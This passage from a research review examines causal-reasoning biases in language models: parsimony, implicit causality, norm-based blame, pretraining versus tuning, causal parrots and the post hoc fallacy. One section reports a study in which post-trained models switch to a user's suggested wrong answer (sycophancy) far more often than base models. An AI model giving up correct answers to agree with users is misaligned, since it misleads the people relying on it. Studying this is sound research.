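In the easiest problems, the model might read that Amy, Pamela and Jerry are dalpists and that all three are rainy. The intended answer is that dalpists are rainy. An answer counts as valid if it explains every observation, and as fully correct only if it matches the hidden facts. Sun and Saparov also score how economical a valid answer is:

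quality = average uses per proposed hypothesis / average uses per hidden fact

A "use" is one appearance of a hypothesis in the proofs that derive the observations. "Dalpists are rainy" has three uses, one for each individual, and scores 1. If a model instead repeats that Amy, Pamela and Jerry are each rainy, each of these three hypotheses has only one use, so the answer scores 1/3. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores 0.

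The seven models in the study's current version include GPT-5.4 and o3. With one hidden fact and the simplest tree, every model gave both valid and fully correct answers more than 80% of the time. With several hidden facts, accuracy fell below 50% for all but GPT-4o when the tree grew from one level to two, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. In the four-level problems, every model gave valid answers at least 20% of the time, but almost none were the simplest ones. The two reasoning models did better than Llama 3 70B, and their answers to the smaller problems were often nearly all valid, but they too found the simplest answer less often than a valid one.

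Some models added rules that a broader rule already covered, and others gave the observations themselves as the explanation. Eight worked examples of the same difficulty helped with the larger trees, but eight easy examples made little difference.

These results don't show that the models prefer complicated explanations, because a model may have failed to find the simplest one. The sample prompts also ask only for hypotheses that explain all the observations. To measure a preference, researchers would have to let the model choose between a simple explanation and a complicated one, as Lombrozo did with her students. Sun and Saparov conclude that models do not match human parsimony, but they never asked people to solve the problems. Their three human judges only chose among ready-made answers and were told to favour concise ones. The judges agreed with the quality score 79% of the time.

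The score also rewards broad claims, which are not always safer. If the evidence covers rats and squirrels, one rule about all rodents can explain it more economically than two separate rules. But the broader rule can't be more probable, because it implies both of the others and also makes claims about other rodents. Sun and Saparov justify their score by assuming that theories with fewer basic statements have a higher prior probability, though a cautious learner could reasonably disagree with that assumption.

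### Whom the verb points to

Most English speakers who read "Sally frightened Mary because she..." take "she" to be Sally. If the verb is "feared", they take "she" to be Mary. Linguists call this implicit causality, because the verb suggests who was responsible before the sentence gives a reason. "Frighten" and "annoy" point to the subject, while "fear", "admire" and "praise" point to the object.

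The effect is very strong in people. In a German experiment that Zarrieß, Gröner and colleagues (2022) use for comparison in *This isn't the bias you're looking for*, people who continued a sentence after "because" referred to the subject 87.4% of the time with verbs like "annoy" and 4.0% of the time with verbs like "fear". After "and so", which introduces a consequence, the pattern reversed, to 4.8% for verbs like "annoy" and 77.9% for verbs like "fear".

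This test suits base models because it needs no instructions. If the sentence is about a man and a woman, the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word show which person the model predicts the text will mention.

#### Early results in English

Davis and van Schijndel (2020), in *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models*, built 6,888 such sentences from 246 verbs and tested 25 networks of the older LSTM design and two transformers. The LSTMs showed no meaningful effect. Transformer-XL, trained on the same 103 million words, showed an effect only for pronouns that referred to the subject. GPT-2 XL, trained on far more text, followed the human pattern for both subjects and objects. The models differed in size as well as design and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered.

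In the same year, Upadhye, Bergen and Kehler (2020), in *Predicting Reference*, reported mostly negative results for Transformer-XL and a smaller GPT-2. They varied how the prompt ended and measured the probability that the next pronoun would refer to the subject:

| End of the prompt | GPT-2, verbs that point to the subject | GPT-2, verbs that point to the object | Transformer-XL, verbs that point to the subject | Transformer-XL, verbs that point to the object |
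|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| "because" | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| "and as a result" | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Davis and van Schijndel used only prompts with "because", and after "because" both models in the table also lean in the human direction, by 21 and 16 percentage points. After a full stop, the effect vanishes or reverses in the models, but people still show it because they expect the next sentence to give a reason. These models seem to have learned something about whom a reason will concern, but not to expect a reason unless a word like "because" introduces one.

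Even the GPT-2 XL result had limits. In "Anna scolded the chef of the aristocrats who...", the verb makes people more likely to expect a clause about the chef, because that clause could explain the scolding. Davis and van Schijndel found no reliable effect of this kind in any model. GPT-2 XL preferred the first noun (here, the chef) in 23% of sentences with such verbs and 9% of those with neutral verbs, but it usually chose the nearer noun. Its internal activations distinguished the two kinds of verb, but this information had little influence on its predictions.

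Kementchedjhieva, Anderson and Søgaard (2021), in *John praised Mary because he?*, found that verbs biased several pretrained models, to different degrees, toward one person as the cause. This bias interfered when the sentence went on to give a cause that did not fit the verb.

#### Other languages

People show implicit causality in many languages, so a model that had learned something general about causes should show it in each language it knows. Davis and van Schijndel (2021), in *Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning*, tested BERT and RoBERTa models trained separately on four languages. The models filled in a blank, as in "the man admired the woman because ___ was there". English BERT gave "she" a score of 0.97 and "he" 0.01. All the English and Chinese models showed the effect, but it was weak or absent in the Spanish and Italian ones.

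Spanish and Italian speakers usually leave out subject pronouns, so models of these languages may assign little probability to any pronoun in the blank. To test whether this was hiding the effect, Davis and van Schijndel fine-tuned the models on about 4,000 sentences to which they had added the missing pronouns, and the effect appeared. They had alternated the gender of the added pronouns regardless of meaning, so the new sentences could hardly have taught the models which person a pronoun tends to refer to after each verb. That knowledge probably came from pretraining. Removing pronouns from English and Chinese training sentences weakened the effect.

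The German results are harder to reconcile with the idea that models learn people's assumptions about causes. Zarrieß and colleagues found that a BERT model chose the same person as people do in only 58% of cases and a GPT-2 model in only 56%, where guessing would give 50%. The choice also depended on names. With verbs like "annoy", BERT favoured the subject in 8% of prompts when the subject was a woman's first name, and in 82% when it was "Frau" and a surname. No assumption about causes would explain that difference. GPT-2 nearly always favoured the object.

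#### Newer base models

In *Implicit Causality-biases in humans and LLMs*, Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of models in German. Only the largest model trained purely on German, which has 6.4 billion weights, came closer to people's choices of whom to refer to. None of the models shared the human preference for giving a reason.

The same group then compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions in *Instruction tuning modulates discourse biases in language models* (2025). Each model completed 6,080 German sentences. The researchers tested whether the type of verb reliably affected how often the models referred to the subject after "because". They also correlated this rate for each verb with its rate after "and so". In people this correlation is −0.94, since the person who causes a feeling is rarely the one who acts on it.

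| Model | Verb effect after "because", base | Verb effect after "because", tuned | Correlation, base | Correlation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | No | No | 0.07 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | Yes | 0.09 | −0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Yes | −0.08 | −0.74 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | Yes | Yes | −0.73 | −0.92 |

In a second experiment, the prompt ended with a comma, so the continuation could give a reason, a contrast, a time or something else. People gave a reason 81% of the time, and the base models only 15–17%. After tuning, the smallest model still gave few reasons (12%), but the others ranged from 41% to 93%.

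Kankowski and colleagues think that pretraining teaches a model the difference between the two kinds of verb and that instruction tuning makes the model act on it. The smallest model fits this account, since it showed no effect after "because" before or after tuning. But the researchers did not examine the models' internals or the tuning data, so tuning could instead have taught the pattern to the two middle-sized Llama models. The tuned models also had the advantage of an instruction to continue the sentence, while the base models received only the sentence.

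An 8-billion-weight base model might still show the bias in another language or on another measure. GPT-2 XL, which is much smaller, showed it in English. The German study scored whole continuations, not just the probability of the next pronoun, and the Llama models had probably seen far less German than English. Testing the newer base models on the English sentences from 2020 would remove much of this uncertainty.

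#### Chat models

The verb in a sentence can affect whom an explanation is about more strongly in chat models than in people. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT complete sentences such as "Gary feared Anna because...". ChatGPT referred to the object (here, Anna) 95% of the time after verbs like "fear" and never after verbs like "scare".

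Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a much weaker effect in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, which tested four instruction-tuned models with four kinds of prompt. The closest result to the human one came from Llama 3.3 70B, which predicted that the next sentence would begin with the subject of the first 19.4 percentage points more often after verbs that point to the subject. The difference in people was 47.2 points. Some prompts reversed the effect in a smaller Llama model. The first sentence ended in a full stop, so here too nothing indicated that a reason would follow. Lam and colleagues also tried base models, but these could not follow the instructions reliably.

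### The person who broke the rule

Implicit causality concerns a reason that the text has yet to give. In other cases the text describes everything that happened, and the reader only has to decide which part of it to call the cause. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Suzy is sitting on a merry-go-round horse that can hold only one child. Billy gets on too, although he isn't allowed to, and the horse breaks under their combined weight.

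The horse would not have broken if either child had been absent, so under an AND rule both are causes. People asked whether Billy caused the damage still tend to say yes, and they often select the event that violated a norm. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) explains that the norm can be a rule about what should happen or a fact about what usually happens. People can understand how the horse broke and still pick out one true cause from several, often the one that someone could most reasonably have changed.

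For MoCa, Nie and colleagues collected 144 stories from 20 papers on human causal judgement and labelled each for six factors:

- whether the outcome needed all the events or just one
- whether the person knew what they were doing
- whether the norm was a rule or a statistical regularity
- whether the event was normal or abnormal
- whether the person acted or failed to act
- whether the event came early, late or at the same time as the others

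Twenty-five people answered yes or no to each story's causal question. The researchers used these answers to sort the stories into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", and counted how often each model gave the same answer. GPT-4 agreed most often, at 43.1%. GPT-2 XL, a base model, reached 34.4%, while a program that always answered "no" would have scored 34.7%. Even on the stories where people clearly leaned one way, GPT-4 was not much better than chance. Given one "yes" story and one "no" story, it would rate the "yes" story as the more likely "yes" about 61% of the time.

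Five factors besides norms affect the answers, so low agreement doesn't show that a model ignores norms. Nie and colleagues therefore estimated how much each factor shifted the answers of people and of models. The models weighted the factors quite differently from people, and even models from the same company differed from each other. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The stories remain useful because many differ by only a few words, for example in whether Billy had permission.

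### Explanations by purpose

A purpose-based, or teleological, explanation accounts for something by what it is for, which works well for a kettle but badly for a mountain. Psychologists have found that young children accept such explanations even for rocks and clouds, and that educated adults accept more false ones when they have to answer quickly.

For language models, the evidence appears to consist of one bachelor's thesis on two Gemini chat models. This is far too little to establish whether models in general prefer purposes to physical causes as explanations, let alone whether such a preference comes from pretraining. Pretraining could plausibly produce it, because people write a great deal about tools, organs and plans, all of which have functions. Researchers could easily test a base model by comparing the probabilities it assigns to a purpose and to a physical cause after the same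 opening, such as "Mountains have snow on top because", and repeating the comparison with tools and organs.

### One preference or several?

A single preference could produce all four habits. A learner that looked for one strong cause, preferably a person with a goal, would choose one disease over two, blame Billy for the broken horse, hold one of the two people in a sentence responsible, and see purposes in nature. If models had such a preference, those that show one habit strongly should tend to show the others strongly too.

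Because the studies used different models and different kinds of question, they can't directly test whether models have one general preference or separate habits, but their results point towards separate habits. People's choice of whom to mention depends closely on their expectation that a reason will follow. Yet the base version of Mistral NeMo 12B tended to refer to the same person as people do after "because", even though it rarely offered a reason unprompted. The uneven weights in MoCa also suggest separate habits, since one general preference would not obviously make models from the same company differ on individual factors.

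The habits also need different kinds of knowledge. A model could learn which person "frighten" implies is the cause from the words that usually follow the verb, but finding the simplest set of rules for twenty observations requires searching through many combinations. GPT-4's estimates of causal strength in Zhu and Griffiths's experiments are another reason to doubt that the habits are connected. The estimates did not fit the expectation that causes are few and strong, which is the assumption most likely to connect a preference for simplicity with the other three habits.

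## Do these biases come from pretraining or from later training?

Both stages probably contribute, judging by experiments on other biases, such as a preference for guaranteed rewards. Base models usually show these biases weakly or not at all, and instruction tuning brings them out. The base model partly determines which biases appear and in which direction. Hardly any of these biases concern causation, so the experiments are only a rough guide to how models acquire assumptions about causes. Other researchers have asked whether models just repeat causal statements from their pretraining text. Repetition helps models answer causal questions, but it can't explain correct answers about things that no text mentions.

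### Why a finished model can't settle the question

GPT-4o mini's high ratings for useless drugs could come from pretraining text about successful treatments, from worked examples of encouraging advice, or from human raters who preferred confident answers. Testing the finished model more thoroughly would not tell these apart.

Comparing a tuned model with its base version helps show where a bias comes from, but the base model may not treat the prompt as a question. Its answers would then be close to random, which could hide a bias. The comparison also doesn't show whether different tuning data would have had a different effect.

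Researchers can investigate where the biases come from by fine-tuning two base models on each of two datasets. If models fine-tuned on the same data end up with similar biases, the fine-tuning data matter more, but if the similarity is between models with the same base, whatever came before fine-tuning matters more. Researchers also need to repeat each run with several random seeds, which set chance details such as the order of the training examples. Otherwise they could mistake a chance difference for an effect of the data.

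### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran this experiment in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets. OLMo's developers had used Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and assistants, and T5's developers had used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. With three seeds for each combination of model and dataset, there were 12 fine-tuned models.

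The researchers tested every model for 32 biases, 30 of them from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), a benchmark of management decisions. Each test compares a model's answers to two prompts, one neutral and one containing a trigger. In the anchoring test, the model decides how much testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol, and the trigger is a preceding question about whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the trigger moved the model's answer in the direction it typically moves people's answers.

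Changing only the random seed for fine-tuning could change a bias score considerably. OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 with three different seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias. Averaged over all the biases, the standard deviation across seeds was roughly 0.1, about as large as the average absolute score. One fine-tuning run is therefore poor evidence about any one bias, so Itzhak and colleagues compared full sets of 32 scores.

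They grouped the profiles by base model, then regrouped them by fine-tuning data. They compared how well the two groupings fitted using several measures, including the silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for arbitrary ones.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
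| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Only the grouping by base model was significantly better than chance. With scores for individual scenarios instead of one score per bias, both groupings were significantly better than chance, but grouping by base model still had the higher silhouette score (0.066, compared with 0.034).

The results from Itzhak and colleagues support the claim that the base model influenced a tuned model's profile more than the choice between these two datasets did. They don't justify the paper's stronger conclusion that pretraining is the main source of these biases. Profiles from different base models were only about 12% further apart than profiles from the same one. The main pattern in the scenario scores separated OLMo from T5 almost completely, but it accounted for just 16% of the variation.

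OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the effect of the base model may not come entirely from pretraining data. The researchers partly addressed this by testing six publicly available models built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which have similar designs, and the profiles again grouped mainly by base model. The researchers trained the 12 models in the main experiment with LoRA, which might preserve more of the base model's behaviour because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The six public models also help address this concern, because their developers trained all the weights.

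### How tuning can strengthen a bias that depends on the base model

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same first author, found that instruction tuning strengthens some biases. It compared base models with tuned versions on three biases, including belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On invalid arguments, the belief bias score was 0.03 for T5 and 0.39 for its Flan-tuned version, and 0.05 for Mistral 7B and 0.31 for its instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning may add to the effect. The score for the certainty effect, a preference for guaranteed rewards, was 0.24 for text-davinci-002 and 0.67 for text-davinci-003, which also went through reinforcement learning. But OpenAI published few details about how those two models differed.

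Both findings can hold because the 2024 study compared models before and after tuning, while the swap compared tuned models with each other. For example, neither model showed much belief bias on valid arguments before tuning, when OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After tuning on Tulu-2, OLMo averaged −0.20 and T5 averaged 0.08, and after tuning on Flan, they averaged −0.23 and 0.10. Most of the gap between the models appeared after tuning, but its size was similar with either dataset.

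Itzhak and colleagues attribute such results to a latent bias that pretraining creates and fine-tuning exposes. They did not measure this bias directly, and OLMo and T5 could instead have started without it and learned different things from the same data. One result from the 2024 study suggests a latent bias. The base version of Mistral 7B scored 0.03 for the certainty effect, but 0.31 when the prompt included a few unrelated questions that showed the answer format, close to the 0.29 its instruction-tuned version scored without such examples. The other base models stayed near their original scores when given the examples, so this explanation may not apply to them.

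Later training can also weaken a bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites a finding that some intuitive errors common in earlier GPT models became rarer or disappeared in ChatGPT.

### Biases triggered by a hint in the prompt

The evidence that biases come from post-training is stronger for those triggered by a misleading hint. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a wrong answer. The hint for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, was a remark such as "I think the answer is C". Other hints included irrelevant facts, wrongly answered examples and a faked earlier answer from the model. The researchers counted a flip whenever a model gave the right answer without the hint and the hinted answer with it.

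| Model family | Flips, base model | Flips, post-trained model (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,680 |

These counts may exaggerate the contrast, because a base model that knows fewer answers has fewer chances to flip. For OLMo 2, Gupta and colleagues also calculated the flip rate among only the questions that the model answered correctly without a hint. It was 5.3% for the base model and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. A difference in knowledge can't explain such a large jump.

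The researchers also checked whether the base models represented the hints internally without acting on them. They trained linear probes on the base models' activations to predict on which prompts the post-trained version flipped. They left Qwen out of this comparison. In the other base models, the activations carried a clear signal only for the user's suggested answer. For the other hints, they carried almost no signal beyond what the questions themselves could account for.

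Qwen's base model flipped more often than its post-trained version. Its developers had used earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, which Gupta and colleagues think may explain the exception. If they are right, a base model can learn an assistant's habits during pretraining, so comparing base and post-trained versions doesn't cleanly separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

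These results don't contradict the swap, because Gupta and colleagues measured how much each bias grew after pretraining but did not test whether different fine-tuning data would have produced the same pattern of biases. The base model could still influence which hints work best on the fine-tuned version.

### How much of this applies to causal biases?

Neither the seven biases that Gupta and colleagues tested nor the three in *Instructed to Bias* concern causation. Gupta and colleagues call one of theirs "Post Hoc", but the name refers to the faked earlier answer, not to the post hoc fallacy.

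Of the 32 biases in the swap experiment, three come close to being assumptions about causes and explanations. The fundamental attribution error is the habit of explaining other people's actions by their character instead of their circumstances. The illusion of control is overestimating one's own influence on outcomes. Self-serving bias is taking credit for successes and blaming failures on outside causes. The table gives their average scores over three seeds, with belief bias on valid arguments for comparison.

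| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental attribution error | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Illusion of control | 0.10 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Self-serving bias | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

None of the three causal biases follows the base model as clearly as belief bias does. The models showed almost no fundamental attribution error. For the illusion of control, the choice of fine-tuning dataset made an average difference of 0.13, compared with 0.11 for the choice of base model. The dataset also mattered slightly more for self-serving bias. But many differences between seeds are at least as large, so these results aren't good evidence that the biases come from fine-tuning either. The overall conclusion about pretraining therefore can't simply be extended to causal biases.

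A strong causal bias in a chat model may have been weak before post-training, and a weak result from a base model doesn't prove that pretraining had no influence. Implicit causality is one of the few causal biases that researchers have tested on both kinds of model. Mistral NeMo's base version already showed this bias, and tuning strengthened it.

Some causal errors also resemble the hint-triggered biases more than others do. When a model stops being cautious about a correlation because the user wants business advice, only the framing has changed, not the evidence. Post-training is a likely source of that behaviour. The preference for OR rules appears without any such prompting, so there is less reason to suspect post-training. A swap experiment with blicket games or useless drugs could test both guesses without pretraining a new model.

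### The causal parrots argument

Pretraining might also give models a store of causal facts instead of general assumptions about causes. Willig, Zečević and colleagues (2022) introduced this idea in *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?*, and Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) developed it into a formal argument in *Causal Parrots*. They start from a theorem that observations can't determine the effects of interventions unless the learner also makes causal assumptions. A language model only observes text, so in principle it should be unable to answer causal questions, yet it often answers them correctly.

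One explanation is that the training text already contains the answers. A person can learn that higher altitude causes lower temperature by taking measurements on many mountains or by reading it in an encyclopedia. A model can learn this from text without being able to work it out from measurements.

One of their examples is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which wealth could explain. In a simplified version, three fair coin flips decide the outcome for each country. The first determines whether the country is wealthy. A wealthy country eats a lot of chocolate if the second coin lands heads, and has many laureates if the third does. Other countries have neither. The probabilities are then:

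P(many laureates | much chocolate) = 1/2

P(many laureates | do(much chocolate)) = 1/4

If we observe that a country eats a lot of chocolate, we learn that it is wealthy, which raises the probability that it has many laureates from 1/4 to 1/2. If we make a country eat more chocolate, the probability stays at 1/4. A table of chocolate consumption and laureates contains only the first result, but a sentence stating that wealth causes both gives readers the causal graph, which lets them work out the second. Ordinary correlations between words in text can therefore encode the effects of interventions.

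Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when its training data contained the relevant fact and repeating it was the best way to reduce prediction error. They acknowledge that checking these conditions is close to infeasible. Their experiments therefore test only how often models answer correctly, which can't confirm the conjecture.

Early results were poor enough to fit the argument that language models only repeat causal facts stored from their training text. On 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 got 45% right, Aleph Alpha's Luminous 50%, and Meta's OPT 20%. GPT-4 got all 20 right, though an earlier version of the paper was online before GPT-4 was trained and may have been in its training data. But GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things such as "Quab"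 and "Blaong". It could not have memorised what causes a Quab, so it must have applied a general rule to the statements in the prompt. A defender of the argument could reply that the training text contained many examples of that rule, but applying a rule to new cases still takes more than recalling a stored fact.

For the same reason, memorised facts alone can't account for general causal biases, such as the high ratings that models gave to invented treatments.

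### Does seeing a causal statement in pretraining help?

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, counted causal statements in the public pretraining data of two models, OLMo and BLOOM. Both models generally answered questions about a causal relation more accurately when the correct statement appeared more often in that data. In OLMo's data, for example, "smoking causes lung cancer" appeared 13,652 times and the reverse claim 99 times.

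Frequent relations may also be easier for other reasons, so Feng and colleagues ran an experiment with 100 invented causal relations between made-up words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted each relation into ordinary documents up to 1,000 times and fine-tuned an instruction-tuned OLMo on those documents. The more often a relation appeared, the more accurately the model answered questions about it. Adding reversed or negated versions made the model less confident in the original. This is good evidence that models learn causal claims through repetition, although the researchers added the claims after post-training, not during pretraining.

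Feng and colleagues also found that models don't always repeat what they have learned. GPT-4o accepted 87% of a set of well-known causal relations when the prompt gave no context, but only 35% when the prompt described circumstances that weakened them, such as light rain and good drainage for "rain causes flooding". For BLOOM, a base model, the rate fell only from 79% to 70%.

Memorisation can also inflate test scores. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models did worse on causal questions based on text newer than their training data. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether models could reconstruct missing parts of the causal graphs in common benchmarks, and the results cast doubt on whether those benchmarks test reasoning.

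*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, September 2025) seems to suggest the opposite. The study compared conclusions from medical abstracts in the Pile, the text collection used to pretrain Pythia and GPT-J, with conclusions published after the models' training. It also tested other models, including Dolly, an instruction-tuned version of Pythia. Each model classified sentences as stating a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship.

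Accuracy on the old and new sentences differed by less than 1.5 percentage points for every model trained on the Pile. The models also chose a sentence's original wording over paraphrases 24.8% of the time, about the 25% expected by chance. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues conclude that the models lack a structured representation of causes, and that more exposure to causal examples would not fix this.

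The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. The Pile-trained models classified between 17.5% and 25.1% of sentences correctly, no better than guessing. If a model can't do the task, familiarity with a sentence can't help. The researchers also note that reliable memorisation can take more than 100 repetitions, while many of these sentences may have appeared only once or a few times. In addition, the parrots argument predicts that models will recall whether X causes Y, which is a different skill from recognising what kind of claim a sentence makes. The null result is therefore compatible with the effect of repetition that Feng and colleagues found.

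The study is more informative about instruction tuning, because Pythia and Dolly share the same pretraining. The 7-billion-weight versions were about equally accurate, at 25.1% and 24.0%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.13 for Pythia and 0.36 for Dolly. In the 12-billion-weight versions, the gaps were 0.15 and 0.56. Tuning made the models much more confident in their judgements about causal language but no more accurate.

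## What causal relations does a model infer from facts about time and order?

When a language model learns only that one event came before another, it tends to infer that the earlier event caused the later one. Joshi and colleagues found this in Llama 2 after fine-tuning it on invented events, and larger versions made this inference more often. The tendency appeared only when the training sentences varied in word order. When every sentence named the earlier event first, the model learned the order of the names and almost nothing about causes. Word order also limits what models learn from simpler facts. After training on "A is B", a model often can't answer a question that starts from B, a failure called the reversal curse.

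### An invented world of 100 events

Joshi and colleagues studied whether a model can infer causal relations that aren't stated in its training text. Because a model may have memorised the causes of real events, they invented 100 events, named them "event1" to "event100", and connected them in a random causal graph. A second graph sorted the events into 12 types, and these types determined which events happened together and which came first. Effects never came before their causes.

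A program generated 40,000 short scenarios from these graphs, 36,000 for training and 4,000 for validation. Each scenario stated facts about pairs of events from a few causal chains, using up to six sentence templates for each kind of fact. Some facts were about time ("event40 happened before event28") and some were about place ("event4 and event96 did not take place in the same location"). Others were counterfactuals, written as a question about whether one event would have happened without another, with the answer "yes" or "no".

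The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 separately on each kind of fact. None of the fine-tuning sentences stated that one event caused another, so the model had to combine the new facts with something it had learned earlier to answer a causal question.

For a pair of events X and Y, there were three possible answers: X causes Y, Y causes X, or neither causes the other. Every test sentence ended with the number of an event. The researchers measured the probability of that number given the rest of the sentence, such as:

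P("2" | "event1 can cause event")

They averaged this over the different wordings of each answer and took the answer with the highest average as the model's choice. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The main test set contained only pairs in which X directly causes Y. Its reported percentages are all multiples of 1/108, so it probably had 108 pairs. That is enough to detect large effects but not differences of a few percentage points.

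### Word order instead of causes

In one version of the time data, every sentence named the earlier event first, as in "X preceded Y". Another version named the later event first, as in "Y followed X". The 7-billion-weight model identified X as the cause this often:

| Wording in training | Correct when the test wording is "X causes Y" | Correct when the test wording is "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
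| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The model succeeded only when the test sentence named the events in the same order as the training sentences. After training on "X preceded Y", it preferred "X causes Y" to "Y causes X", but it also preferred "X is caused by Y" to "Y is caused by X". Llama 2 models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters behaved the same way.

Joshi and colleagues call this a position heuristic, and describe it as inferring that whatever the text mentions first is the cause. Their results suggest that the model learned only which number tends to follow which. A model that took X to be the cause would have recognised the relation in either wording, but when the test combined both wordings, the model trained on "X preceded Y" chose the right direction only 23.14% of the time. It also preferred the familiar order in sentences like "X is related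 to Y", which have no causal direction.

The heuristic was easy to weaken. The gap between the two test wordings shrank when just 10% of the training sentences named the events in the opposite order.

In the researchers' count of causal pairs in the Pile, the effect came first about 39% of the time. This mixture is much more even than the one that weakened the position heuristic in fine-tuning, which makes it less likely that pretraining creates a strong one. The researchers take the count as support for the heuristic, but some of the pairs have a conventional order. "HIV/AIDS", for example, counts as a cause before its effect whatever the sentence is about. The heuristic in this experiment more likely came from the uniform sentences used in fine-tuning.

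### Conclusions from time, place and counterfactuals

Joshi and colleagues then mixed the word order in all the training data and tested what the 7-billion-parameter model could infer from each kind of fact.

| Fact in training | Conclusion tested | Correct | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happened before Y | Y does not cause X | 76.85% | 50% |
| X and Y happened in different places | Neither causes the other | 84.5% | 33.3% |
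| Y would not have happened without X | X causes Y | 28.70% | 33.3% |
| Y would have happened without X | X does not cause Y | 53.5% | 50% |

The conclusion from time is always valid, but the one from place is a rule of thumb, since a storm in one state can cause a flood in another through intermediate events. The wording may also have helped the model, because "X and Y did not happen in the same place" resembles the correct answer, "there is no causal relation between X and Y".

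The failure with counterfactuals is more surprising, because if Y has no other causes and would not have happened without X, then X caused Y. The model chose this answer for about 31 of the 108 pairs, while guessing would give 36 on average. This difference could be chance, so the model was probably guessing rather than consistently drawing the wrong conclusion. Larger models did better than chance at ruling out X as a cause when Y would have happened anyway, but not at identifying X as the cause when Y depended on it.

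The form of the sentences may explain part of this. Each counterfactual names both events before the "yes" or "no" that reveals whether one depends on the other, so the model learns to predict the second event's number before it reaches that word. The test then measures how strongly the model expects one number after another, and that part of the sentence carries no causal information. Two of the six printed templates also ask whether X would have happened without X, though this may be a misprint, since the paper's sample sentences don't have this fault. Either way, the result is weak evidence about whether Llama 2 understands counterfactuals, because the model might still draw the right conclusion from one in its prompt.

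### The post hoc fallacy

After training on time facts in mixed order, the models also tended to infer that X causes Y from the fact that X happens before Y, which Joshi and colleagues identify as the post hoc fallacy. When the only options were "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y", the 7-billion-parameter model chose the causal claim for 71.29% of the pairs. With three options, models of all three sizes chose it more often than chance, and the rate rose from the smallest model to the largest.

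Results from *CLEAR-3K* also suggest that larger models accept causal claims more readily. Among the 21 models tested, which had 0.5 to 72 billion weights, the smaller ones rejected too many causal explanations and the larger ones accepted too many.

The post hoc result is unusually relevant to pretraining. The fine-tuning data contained no causal claims, so the models must have learned to associate "happened before" with "causes" in earlier training. If they were fine-tuned from the base versions of Llama 2, as seems likely, that earlier training was pretraining.

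The fallacy also makes the model's success with time order less impressive. A model that assumes earlier events cause later ones would reject "Y causes X" when X comes first, even if it hadn't learned that effects can't come before their causes.

#### The "errors" were true

Every pair in this test was a real cause and its effect, so the answers counted as errors were true in the invented world but reached by faulty inference. A doctor who blames every illness on the patient's last meal makes the same mistake, but would look very accurate in a ward full of people with food poisoning.

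This matters even more for Joshi and colleagues' attempt to correct the fallacy. They added explicit statements to the training data, such as "event10 can cause event12" and "event6 does not cause event8", and then tested causal pairs that had no such statement. The model now chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y", and the researchers conclude that fine-tuning can correct the fallacy. But these pairs were real causes too, so the model was denying true causal relations. The best answer, that time order does not show whether X causes Y, was not an option. The model may have learned this about time order, or it may just have become more inclined to answer "no relation".

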